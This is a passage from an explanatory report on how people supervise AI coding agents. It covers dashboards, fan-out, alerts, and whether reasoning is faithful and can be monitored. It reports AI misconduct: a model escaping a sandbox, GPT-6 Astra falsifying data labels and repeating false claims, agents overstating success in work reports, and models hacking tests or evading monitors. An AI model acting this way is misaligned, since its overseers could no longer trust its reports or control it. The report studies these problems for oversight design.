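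The earlier interviews are consistent with this. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. They talked most about reviewing finished work and rarely watched an agent in real time. Most never set out to read its reasoning. When they suspected trouble during a run, the cue was often indirect, such as an unusually long running time. Two found redirecting an agent partway through unreliable, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Someone who works like this mainly has to decide during a run whether to stop the agent.

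The developers also relied on shortcuts in their reviews. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and changes for anything odd, and in unfamiliar areas they tended to trust the agent. Each shortcut points to a fact that the display should establish. People who read the plan instead of the work, for instance, need to see where the two differ. A plan also leaves out detail, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, notes that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the inputs to a single command.

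Both studies have limits. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked for the same company as the researchers, and they mostly gave their agents small tasks, which are easier to leave unmonitored. The 19 developers saw Sheridan's stages before they drew their diagrams, which may have influenced how they divided their work. Neither study measured whether any of these habits catches more errors.

### Setting the terms in advance

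Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that supervision of agents should shift towards the period before the run. In their example, an agent handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves each reply, she loses the benefit of having the agent, but if she looks only at weekly patterns, she may not learn that it disclosed unpublished results until the harm is done.

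One proposal is that the supervisor write a "normative agenda" containing rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back to her. After each period of work, she inspects the records and revises the agenda. In Sheridan's terms, she plans and teaches before the run and learns after it. Monitoring continues, but the agenda determines when it leads to an intervention.

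Values belong in the agenda because an agent can get every small decision right and still miss the larger purpose. Baum and colleagues describe a self-driving car that brakes and merges correctly but treats a trip as a race, when the driver wanted above all to arrive safely. A human assistant would learn much of what the supervisor values from training and conversation. An agent has no comparable background, so the supervisor has to write those values down.

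Baum and colleagues make a philosophical argument and do not test whether people can write such agendas or whether agents follow them. They acknowledge that the scheme can fail in specification, translation, compliance or inspection. The GitHub case looks like a failure of compliance, because OpenAI had stated the rule and the model broke it. The scheme is also weak if the agent itself has to recognise when to hand a decision back, because that is the ability *LHAW* found lacking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes a related criticism of Anthropic's framework, which emphasises instructions at the start and agents that call the user back. The paper argues that people must be able to see into the process independently.

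Ordinary software should check the conditions wherever possible. *The Work Behind Delegation* quotes a developer on Reddit who distinguished written guidance from a hook, a small program that the harness runs automatically at a set point. The agent may give written guidance less weight as a session grows longer, but the hook runs every time. But the sandbox in the GitHub case was also software, and the model found a way around it. Long runs with access to anything valuable therefore still need some monitoring, even if a program does most of it.

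### Proposals to extend the three levels to all agents

Several authors have extended the levels of situation awareness from vehicles to agents in general. In *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025) combine three levels of transparency (status, reasons and expected outcome) with three levels of task (the immediate action, the short-term plan and the overall goal), so a designer can ask for each kind of information at each level of task. They recommend giving reasons and predictions during planning and shorter status messages during execution, especially when time is short.

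Li and colleagues put an agent's goals in Level 2 and its planned actions in Level 3, while the SAT model puts both in Level 1. A team that borrows from both should choose one numbering scheme before it compares displays.

Li and colleagues demonstrate their proposal on three scenarios but do not test it with users, and most of the research behind it concerns robots and vehicles. Lou and colleagues also keep perception, comprehension and projection as a framework, but they doubt that repeated exchanges will bring a person's and an agent's understanding closer together, as the theory assumes for human teams. When goals and plans keep changing, each update might make a misunderstanding worse.

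Interviews give some independent support for the content of the levels. In interviews for *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), early builders of multi-agent systems said they wanted to see what an agent was working on and what it knew when it made a decision, and to know what a tool could and could not do. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), a review, similarly says an operator must understand the system's state, its likely next actions and its "performance boundaries". The SAT levels describe the current task and have no obvious place for limits that hold across tasks, which are closer to Lyons's idea of knowing how a robot generally works.

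These interviews record what builders want, and the review describes the validation of transparency models as inconclusive. None of these sources shows that a three-level display helps people supervise language-model agents better.

### An example: moving a web service to a new database

One of the 19 developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* spent his session moving a blog to PostgreSQL, a database system. A larger version of this task shows what an analysis for a software agent could look like. Suppose an online shop asks an agent to move its orders from MySQL, another database system, to PostgreSQL. The agent has to design the new tables, copy the data, adapt the shop's code and prepare the switch.

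| Supervisor's question | SAT level | Stage | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which databases can the agent reach, and can it change the live one? | 1 | Plan | Account permissions, read from the databases themselves |
| What is the agent taking for granted about downtime, old records and other programs that use the data? | 2, with uncertainty | Plan | The agent's list of assumptions, with the shop's answer to each |
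| Which steps can nobody undo? | 3 | Plan | The migration scripts and a trial restoration of the backup |
| Is the agent working on the copy or on the live database? | 1 | Monitor | The database address in the harness's log |
| Did anything cross the agreed limits while I was away? | 1 | Wait | Alerts from the harness and the database server |
| Why did the agent change these values? | 2 | Review | The old and new values, with the agent's stated reason as a lead |
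| Did all the data arrive intact? | 1 | Review | A comparison of both databases by a script that the agent did not write |
| What will happen to orders that customers place during the switch? | 3 | Review, before the switch | A rehearsal on a copy, with simulated orders |
| If the new database fails after a day, can we go back without losing that day's orders? | 3 | Review, before the switch | A rehearsal of the return |
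| Did the latest correction change anything else? | 1 | Teach | A comparison of code and data before and after the correction |
| Which rule would have prevented this mistake? | None | Update Assets | The record of corrections |

The question about corrections comes from a complaint in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Developers felt they had to review everything again after each fix, because the agent might have altered other parts of the code. A display that isolates the latest changes would reduce this work.

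The second question is the hardest to answer from the harness's records. With some settings, MySQL accepts an all-zero date, which shops may have used for orders with no known date. PostgreSQL rejects such dates, so the agent must leave the field blank, drop the order or invent a date, and the request includes no instruction on which to choose. If the agent enters 1 January 1970, every order will reach PostgreSQL and the row counts will match, but the shop's reports will show sales from 1970.

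A list of assumptions would reveal this choice if the agent included it, but the supervisor need not depend on that. A query that counts impossible dates in the old database would reveal the problem before the run, as would a comparison of old and new values afterwards. For each question in such a table, it helps to ask whether any evidence would remain if the agent's account were wrong.

### Limits, assumptions and irreversible effects

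The migration table doesn't list commands because an agent with a command line could copy the orders in hundreds of ways, and the supervisor has no reason to prefer most of them. Mirsky and colleagues likewise propose letting users constrain an agent's choices without specifying every action, an idea they trace to work on planning for drones. Instead of listing actions, the designer can compile three other lists.

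One list sets out limits, which must stay true however the agent works. Developers on Reddit described writing a "change contract" that names the files an agent may edit, the behaviour they expect and what it must not touch. Another defined a task as done when a given test passed and nothing outside one file had changed. For the shop, a limit might be that the agent connects only to the copy until the owner approves the switch. Limits are safer when they state what is allowed, because a list of permitted databases also excludes any that nobody remembered. One developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* instead kept a deny list of things the agent must never delete, which protects only what its author thought of.

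The agent should list its assumptions separately from the plan, because it will keep making them after the plan is approved. Each entry should say what the agent assumed, which part of the work depends on it and how someone could check it. An entry such as "312 orders had no date, so I entered them as 1 January 1970" lets the shop's owner reject the assumption. The list will never be complete, because an agent cannot report a gap it hasn't noticed, so the reviewer still has to compare the result with the original data.

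The last list contains effects that nobody can reverse, or can reverse only with great difficulty. The designer should define these by their result, because the same command can be harmless in one place and destructive in another. Deleting a table from the copy takes a few minutes to undo, while deleting it from the live database may lose orders permanently. Some effects are easy to overlook because they leave the data intact. If the agent tests the shop's code with real customer records, the code may email those customers. Publication also belongs on this list. OpenAI quickly closed the proposal on GitHub, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record submissions cited it.

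## Showing the status of one or many agents at a glance

Several questions in the migration table belong to Level 1 of the SAT model, such as which database the agent is using and whether it crossed a limit. A supervisor with one agent can look up the answers in its trace. A supervisor with four agents in four windows must first find out which of them needs attention, often in the few seconds between other tasks.

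### Five states to tell apart

A status display should distinguish five states, because each calls for a different response.

| State | What the supervisor should do | Evidence that does not depend on the agent's account |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Leave it alone | A command is running, or the model is returning text |
| Waiting for input | Answer the question, or allow or deny the action | An approval prompt is open, or the agent has called a tool for asking questions |
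| Stalled | Look at the last step, then stop or redirect the agent | Nothing has happened for longer than such a step normally takes, or the same call keeps returning the same result |
| Failed | Find the cause and restart | The program has crashed, or the run has reached its limit on steps, time or cost |
| Finished but unchecked | Review the work | The agent has stopped, and nobody has accepted the result |

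"Failed" should describe the whole run. Agents often get an error from a command, read it and try something else, so a display that turned red at every error would be red much of the time. The last state needs its own label because people easily read "done" as "correct".

The display should take these states from the harness wherever possible. A crashed agent cannot report the crash, and one that keeps repeating a failing command may describe every attempt as progress.

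When the model replies without a tool call, the harness cannot determine whether it has finished, asked a question or given up, because all three look the same in the log. A separate tool for asking questions removes some of this ambiguity. For existing products without one, *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a second language model to check the logs for inactivity, errors, questions and completion messages. The second model interprets text and can be wrong, so a display that uses this method should also show the plain event, such as "no activity for six minutes".

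Elapsed time is a safer choice for a status display than a predicted wait. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a side panel for people waiting for an agent. The panel detects the start and end of each wait from the browser's network traffic. They tried using a language model to predict how long a wait would last, but the predictions were inaccurate and tended to be too long, so they used elapsed time instead.

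### Fan-out: how many agents one person can keep busy

Much earlier, robotics researchers faced the problem of one person supervising several machines. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* uses the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can operate at once. This number depends on neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot can usefully run alone, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the person then needs to get it going again. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* uses neglect time as its measure of autonomy.

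Suppose an agent can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention. During those 12 minutes the supervisor has time to attend to 12/4 = 3 other agents. Adding the first agent gives the formula:

Fan-out = NT/IT + 1 = 12/4 + 1 = 4

The supervisor attends to the four agents at minutes 0, 4, 8 and 12, and returns to the first at minute 16, just as it runs out of useful work. This schedule has no slack. In practice an agent may stand idle because the supervisor is busy with another one or has not noticed that it stopped. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies drone operators, extended the formula by adding this waiting time (WT) to the interaction time. With an average wait of 2 minutes, the result falls to three agents:

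Fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1 = 12/(4 + 2) + 1 = 3

The extended formula helps show how a status display can be useful. An alert that the supervisor notices at once cuts waiting time, and in this example removing the wait entirely would let the supervisor handle a fourth agent. A display that helps the supervisor remember what the agent was doing cuts interaction time. Neither lets the agent work alone for longer.

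Coding agents break several of the formula's assumptions, most importantly that interaction time stays the same however long the agent runs. A robot may need only a new destination after driving for an hour, but a coding agent that runs that long leaves an hour's worth of code to review. If review takes one minute for every three minutes of work, a 12-minute run needs 4 minutes of review and a 60-minute run needs 20. Fan-out is 4 in both cases, so the agent's greater autonomy doesn't let the supervisor manage more agents.

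The ratio may be much worse for someone who reads everything. Long and colleagues cite a blog post estimating that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. Reading would then take at least 3.5 times as long as writing, so fan-out would be about 1.3 at best. The estimate is rough, and agents also spend time on tests and searches that produce no code, but it suggests that developers who run many agents skip much of the code or rely on other checks.

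Another assumption is that the machines work independently. Crandall and Cummings (2007) state this for their robots. But two coding agents may edit the same file, or one may need the other's result. A developer whom Long and colleagues interviewed found that sorting out such overlaps took longer than doing the tasks one after the other.

Switching between agents also takes time and effort that the basic fan-out formula leaves out. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the formula assumes ideal conditions, in which the operator moves from robot to robot in sequence and false alarms play no part. When developers return to an agent, they often have to work out again what it was doing. One told Long and colleagues that by the time he got back to his first window, he had forgotten what he had asked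 for there.

Neglect time is hard to determine for a coding agent. The robotics model assumes that someone can tell when a robot's performance has fallen too low. An agent that has misunderstood its task may keep editing files and passing tests, so it may have stopped doing useful work long before the screen shows a problem. The formula is therefore better for comparing displays than for deciding how many agents to start.

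### ParallelPilot: a dashboard for several coding agents

Long and colleagues tested whether better support lets developers handle more agents. In June 2026 they interviewed 14 developers and researchers at their own organisation who regularly ran several agents at once. Eight of them typically ran three agents. Most had started running several because they disliked waiting for one to finish, and all 14 found that coordinating and monitoring them took real effort.

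Participants improvised ways to keep track of their agents. Ten arranged their windows so that they could see every session at a glance, and some watched for a spinner to stop. They usually stepped in when an agent finished, asked a question, hit an error or took unexpectedly long. They most often missed questions and errors, which needed the quickest response. Several discovered that an agent had been stuck only when they returned to its window.

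ParallelPilot has three components, which work alongside the developer's usual tools:

- **Planning interface.** A language model analyses the tasks and identifies which depend on others or would change the same file. It proposes which agent should do what and in which order, and the developer can edit the plan.
- **Run-logger.** It keeps the full record of each session, a medium-length summary of decisions and progress, and a one-line summary. A smaller language model writes both summaries.
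- **Dashboard.** Each task has a card under Done, Running Now or Next. A running card is blue. It turns yellow and blinks if the agent asks a question, hits an error or falls silent, and shows a short explanation. A green card means that the agent reports completion, and it moves to Done only when the developer accepts the result.

The developer answers questions in the agent's own terminal, which opens with one click from the card.

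In August, 16 other employees tried the system. Most were new to running several agents. Each worked on one small app with ParallelPilot and another without it, for up to 20 minutes per app, using GitHub Copilot both times. Each app had six tasks, including two that changed the same file and two that had to be done in order. The researchers varied which app and which condition came first.

| Measure (average) | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
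|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Clear picture of overall progress (1–7) | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Knew what each agent was working on (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31, not significant |
| Interventions succeeded in redirecting the agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13, not significant |

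Participants completed 63% more tasks per minute with ParallelPilot and used about one more agent at their busiest moment. Fourteen of the 16 preferred it. However, the experiment tested all three components together, so the dashboard may have contributed little to the gain. Participants who reported the largest improvements in coordination also tended to have the largest increases in completed tasks. Those who reported larger improvements in monitoring tended to feel more efficient, but these improvements had no significant link to tasks completed. With 16 people these correlations are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that much of the gain came from planning which agents could work in parallel.

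The experiment also did not require participants to review or merge code, the part of supervision that limits fan-out most. The researchers checked only that each completed task corresponded to a real change. Review would have lengthened interaction time and might have made it harder to keep the extra agent busy.

Long and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of a clear gain in control. ParallelPilot was good at showing when an agent had stopped, but deciding how to redirect an agent requires knowledge of the code. Some participants also felt they had lost knowledge they used to pick up while checking on agents by hand. One described this as "giving up my internal representation", and another became less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely. This resembles the out-of-the-loop problem in aviation, except that here monitoring had become easier. The study may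 also have been too small to detect a small improvement in control.

### AgentGUI: looking up facts in a long run

When a card turns yellow, the supervisor has to find out what happened. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a program for this step that draws each agent as a worker at a desk in a small office. The program also shows several views of each agent's run, including a feed that separates reasoning from tool calls, a timeline of how long each activity took, and a console with the commands.

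Eight people answered questions about recorded runs, such as what files the agent had produced or how the run's time was spent, using AgentGUI and an existing dashboard that contained the same kinds of information. They took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, although one very low score contributed to that difference. AgentGUI saved the most time on questions about output files and the timing of activities.

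A supervisor who looked up two such facts at each intervention would save almost two minutes each time, or nearly half the interaction time in the fan-out example. This estimate is optimistic and comes from a very small study. The researchers gave participants the questions and guidance on where to look, whereas a supervisor has to think of the right question while the agent is still running.

### Alerts that people keep answering

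Unanswered questions waste time because the agent does nothing until someone replies. Watching closely does not always prevent these delays. One of Pu and colleagues' interviewees said he missed the end of runs "all the time", even when he was looking out for it. A supervisor with several agents therefore needs alerts, but too many false alerts also cause problems.

Human-factors researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. People who often find nothing wrong after an alert start to respond late or not at all. This happens easily when real problems are rare. If a group of agents carries out 200 long steps in a day and two of them stall, a detector that catches both but also goes off for 5% of the normal steps will produce about 12 alerts, only two of them real. A developer who has checked four healthy agents in a row has some reason to ignore the fifth alert.

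False alarms also take up time. If they add one minute to each cycle in the fan-out example, interaction time rises from 4 to 5 minutes and fan-out falls from 4 to 3.4, even if the developer never misses a real problem. Long and colleagues do not report how often ParallelPilot's alerts were wrong, so its high ratings for noticing events do not show how people would treat it after a month.

A single time limit for all steps would produce many false alarms, because a full test run may be silent for ten minutes, whereas a file search should take seconds. One developer in the ParallelPilot interviews became suspicious when a deployment that normally took two or three minutes had been running for more than ten. The harness can make the same comparison if it records how long earlier runs took.

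Alerts should also differ in how urgently they interrupt the developer. A question, an approval prompt or a failed run justifies an interruption because it stops the work, while news of a finished run can usually wait for a natural break. If an agent crosses a limit, such as by connecting to the live database, the alert should interrupt immediately even though the agent's state is still "working". Including the agent's question in the alert, as ParallelPilot does, helps the developer judge whether to leave the current task.

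### Waits that are too short to use

Alerts matter less when the agent works alone for only a minute or two. If it works alone for 75 seconds and then needs 4 minutes of attention, the formula gives a fan-out of about 1.3, so starting a second agent makes little sense, though the person still has to fill the 75 seconds.

Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 daily users of agents about waiting for an agent to finish. Ten often watched the agent work, and one had caught it looking in the wrong folder. But most found the trace hard to follow and felt they were wasting time. Eleven switched to other work, and seven mentioned using their phones or social media, which sometimes held their attention longer than they intended. One said a run might take five seconds or an hour, so users couldn't choose a task to fit the wait.

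The researchers then built Sidecar, a second chat beside the main one. It answers questions about the run and lists choices the agent made that the request left open. It cannot change the agent's work by itself. Sixteen people made short videos or simple web tools, once with Sidecar and once without.

The median wait was 72 seconds with Sidecar and 76 without. Participants spent 13% of the waiting time in other browser tabs with Sidecar and 35% without it. They felt less distracted and more involved with Sidecar, and six noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. Without Sidecar, one participant couldn't tell what game the agent was building until it appeared, but with it he saw this early enough to intervene.

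However, the median rating for mental effort doubled from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale. Some participants were still considering the last suggestions when new ones arrived. The study used ratings, logs and interviews and did not score the finished work, so it is unclear whether staying in the tab led to better results. For a routine task, it might be better to let the person leave and rely on a good alert. Several participants who left without such an alert kept returning to check, and one said "your vigilance is everywhere".

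### Watching the agent instead of the website

Many of Sidecar's users also paid more attention to the side panel than to the code in the main chat. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with an agent that operates websites. They built test sites with 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as pre-ticked consent boxes or important terms in small print. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. They could pause a recording, and they signalled approval by letting it continue or disagreement by skipping it.

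The screen showed the agent's plan as text beside the website. Most participants looked back and forth between the two, and eight said they did so repeatedly and often missed actions because the screen changed too fast. Some relied only on the text. Others looked at the website but saw only the product or browser tab the agent had chosen. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones", said one participant. Human-factors researchers call this narrowed focus attentional tunnelling.

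Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when they supervised the agent and 59% when they did the tasks themselves. Yet supervising made them more likely to avoid the manipulation for ten of the 16 designs, less likely for two, and equally likely for four. (The paper's text reports improvement in 14 tasks, which seems to include the four without change.) For pre-ticked boxes, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. Tang and colleagues explain that people often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. They could avoid a manipulation this way without noticing it.

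This kind of caution helps only when the agent does something that looks odd. If it chooses an overpriced product without any visible trouble, a person who sees only that product has no reason to object. The difference in awareness was small and self-reported. Watching a recording is also less demanding than stopping a live agent in time. Even so, the participants' accounts are a reason not to put the agent's messages at the centre of the screen.

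Tang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, marking the agent's actions on the webpage itself, with a short timeline and simple controls to pause or undo. This would remove the need to look back and forth, but a bright marker around the chosen product could narrow the supervisor's attention further. A list of the pages and tabs the agent opened might help by showing the supervisor what the agent had left out.

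### Why a correct status can hide wrong work

If the online shop's agent filled in missing dates with 1 January 1970, its card would still be blue while it copied the orders and green when it stopped. Both colours would be correct, because they only show whether the agent is running. Whether the dates are right depends on the old database and on what the shop's owner wants, which the clock and the list of commands don't show.

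More detail about the run would not solve this problem. In a study by Long and colleagues, participants were much better informed about when agents had finished when they used ParallelPilot, but most did not find the agents' output easier to verify. Of the 16 participants, four said ParallelPilot made verification easier, three said the ordinary tools did, and nine saw no difference.

AgentGUI adds an automated "manager", a language model that turns the task into a list of criteria, examines the files and sends the agent back to work if something is missing. In a trial with 15 required documents, one such audit raised the share of tasks that a small model completed from 44% to 78%. But the program that scored the trial checked only that the documents existed. If a display labels such a run "solved", the supervisor needs to know which criteria the manager applied.

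A more useful card for the shop would therefore show which checks have been done and which have not: "Agent stopped at 14:10. Row counts match. Dates not compared. Nobody has accepted the result." Each item could link to its evidence, so the owner could go straight from "Dates not compared" to the old and new dates.

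## Checking whether an agent's stated reasons are the real ones

When the shop's owner sees the old and new dates, they will want to know why the agent entered 1 January 1970. This is a Level 2 question in the SAT model, and it is harder to answer for a language-model agent than for a drone.

Suppose a drone's route planner adds a bad-weather penalty to each route's flying time in minutes and picks the route with the lower total. The valley takes 12 minutes and has a fog penalty of 10, for a total of 22. The ridge takes 16 minutes and has no fog, so its total is 16. The planner picks the ridge, and the display shows "dense fog in the valley". That reason comes from the number that decided the choice. An engineer can confirm this by setting the penalty to zero, which lowers the valley's total to 12 and makes the planner pick the valley.

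A language model has no such variable to read or reset, so an engineer cannot confirm its stated reason in this way.

Code that an agent writes and runs is a partial exception. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a method in which a model turns a question into a program and the computer runs it to get the answer. The program is a faithful account because it is the procedure that produced the result. If the shop's agent copied the orders with a script, the script shows how a missing date became 1 January 1970, but not why the model wrote that rule. Young also notes that the method does not extend to open-ended reasoning.

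### Reasoning, summaries and later explanations

A button marked "Why?" could display any of three kinds of text:

- **Reasoning written before acting.** Many models write working notes before they produce an answer or a tool call. Researchers call these notes the chain of thought. They can influence the action because the model generates the action with the notes in front of it.
- **The summary shown to the user.** This is the message that accompanies the result. It may leave out things that appear in the working notes.
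- **An explanation given afterwards.** If the supervisor asks why the agent did something, the model generates a new answer from the session history. The harness may already have shortened or removed the original notes.

Explanations that an agent gives after acting deserve particular caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When questioned afterwards, it sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction.

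A follow-up question can still help if it makes the agent look at the evidence again. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that claimed to have repaired a database's missing tables. The user restarted the server, got the same errors and objected. The agent then re-examined its code and found that the code discarded every instruction for creating the tables. The user learned the truth because the agent inspected the code again, which it would not have needed to do to give an explanation from memory.

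### Planting a hint to test faithfulness

Researchers test faithfulness much as the engineer tested the route planner, by changing one input and watching the result. Turpin and colleagues made the approach well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to the blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. The feature changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention it. Young's example of such a feature is an answer suggested by a supposed expert.

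Young used a later version of the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are publicly available. It works as follows:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint. Suppose the model answers B.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to D, which suggests that the hint influenced it.
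4. Read the reasoning from the second run. If it acknowledges the professor's opinion, count it as faithful. If it argues for D on other grounds and leaves the professor out, count it as unfaithful.

The result is a simple proportion:

Faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) measured how often a model's reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. According to Young, the rate was 25% for Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

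Young's own rates were higher and varied widely, from 39.7% for the lowest-scoring model to 89.9% for the highest. Model size had no clear relationship with the results, while the type of hint made a large difference:

| What the hint pointed to | Share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% |
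| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The lowest rate may matter most for agents, because a long session contains many of the model's own earlier choices. An agent could stick to a poor plan because it has already started it, while its stated reasons for continuing are technical. But Young's test used exam questions, so its percentages are not estimates for agents that edit code.

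The rates also depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and different judging criteria may explain the gap. The judging method alone can have a large effect. One language model acting as judge rated 69.7% of Young's 10,276 influenced answers faithful, while a combination of keyword rules and three other judges rated 82.6% faithful. For one model, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. A vendor's single "faithfulness score" therefore means little without the details of the test.

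Which text is checked also matters. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where the model had chosen the hinted answer and searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint.

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

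For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, hint-related words appeared in 93% of the reasoning traces and in none of the 819 answers. Searching for words is crude, since a text can mention a hint without relying on it, but a display showing only the agent's closing message would have left out this clue in more than half of these cases.

Researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) treats contradictory answers as one sign of it. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, then yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful in this study, but not entirely so.

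### The case for reading the reasoning anyway

Some researchers think these tests make written reasoning look worse than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model does many calculations in parallel, so any account in words must omit most of them. An explanation that leaves out a hint may therefore be incomplete but still give real reasons. This is a fair objection to calling such explanations false, but it is less reassuring for a supervisor, because the omitted factor may be the one that would have led them to reject the work.

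In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) ask instead whether a model's written reasoning contains enough for a person or program to notice misbehaviour, a property they call monitorability. Even incomplete reasoning can be monitorable. For instance, models that exploited a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why written reasoning may reveal misbehaviour. The stronger reason, necessity, is that a model planning something complicated has to write some of the plan down. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. The weaker reason, propensity, is that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, though a change in training could end this habit.

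METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested the argument from necessity in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). The researchers chose mathematics questions that a model had failed in all ten attempts and gave it a clue to the answer, so a correct answer showed that the model had used the clue. Some clues were obvious, while others took several steps of arithmetic to work out.

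The reasoning often did not acknowledge the clue, even when the clue was hard, but it nearly always contained the steps needed to work the clue out. Among 21,272 runs with clues that models could not use without written reasoning, METR found three in which the reasoning plausibly contained neither the steps nor a mention of the clue. A second language model, which read the reasoning without seeing the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs that had used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs that had not.

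These results are encouraging, but the researchers used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have led the models to discuss the clues more. Also, as with alerts for stalled agents, most of the detector's alarms would be false if misbehaviour were rare.

Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models from six families with simple hints and with hints that required a calculation. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. They followed the harder hints little more often than chance, and when they did, they worked through the calculation openly. The experiment cannot show whether the models were unable to use the harder hints or just less inclined to.

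Dhoot and Hao also found that how hard a task is depends on the model. Most models needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. A designer therefore cannot assume that a task that required written reasoning from one model will require it from the next.

This evidence supports using the agent's written reasoning in a supervision display more to raise alarms than to give reassurance. A note about disguising a credential is a good reason to stop a run. Korbak and colleagues warn that some harmful actions may need little written reasoning, so a page of harmless notes is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

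### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Korbak and colleagues also warned that monitorability might not last, and a recent model partly supports that concern. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. OpenAI says its concerns rest largely on tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. Overall, OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

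However, the system card reports a decline under ordinary conditions too. In these tests, a second language model read a record of Astra's work and answered questions about it, such as whether a planted piece of information had changed an answer. Astra's reasoning gave this monitor less evidence, mainly because it was shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more.

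In a few tests, longer reasoning still did not match stated reasons to the real ones. One test added a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave grounds that seemed independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers, however, cited the added information more often than Sol's did. Young's study found the opposite pattern, with the reasoning revealing more than the answer, so a display should preserve both the reasoning and the final answer.

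Astra can also complete many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. That weakens the argument from necessity, because fewer tasks require written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were worried about Astra's looped transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. They feared that other companies would extend the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque, but they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

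Reading an agent's reasoning is worthwhile for now, because in OpenAI's tests, monitors with access to it did substantially better than monitors limited to actions and final outputs. A display should also show when little reasoning was recorded. If the notes for a step are empty, "No reasoning recorded" is more accurate than an explanation the model generates later.

### Claims that a supervisor can check against the log

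Logs don't show an agent's real reasons, but many of the agent's other statements can be checked against events that the harness recorded. Yang and colleagues compared 435 work reports from real coding sessions with the underlying records and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support.

The researchers also studied 339 claims from cases where a user objected and the agent then admitted a problem. About 69% overstated success, such as a claim that a feature worked when the agent had only edited the code. Dealing with such a problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time. These cases exclude false claims that no user noticed.

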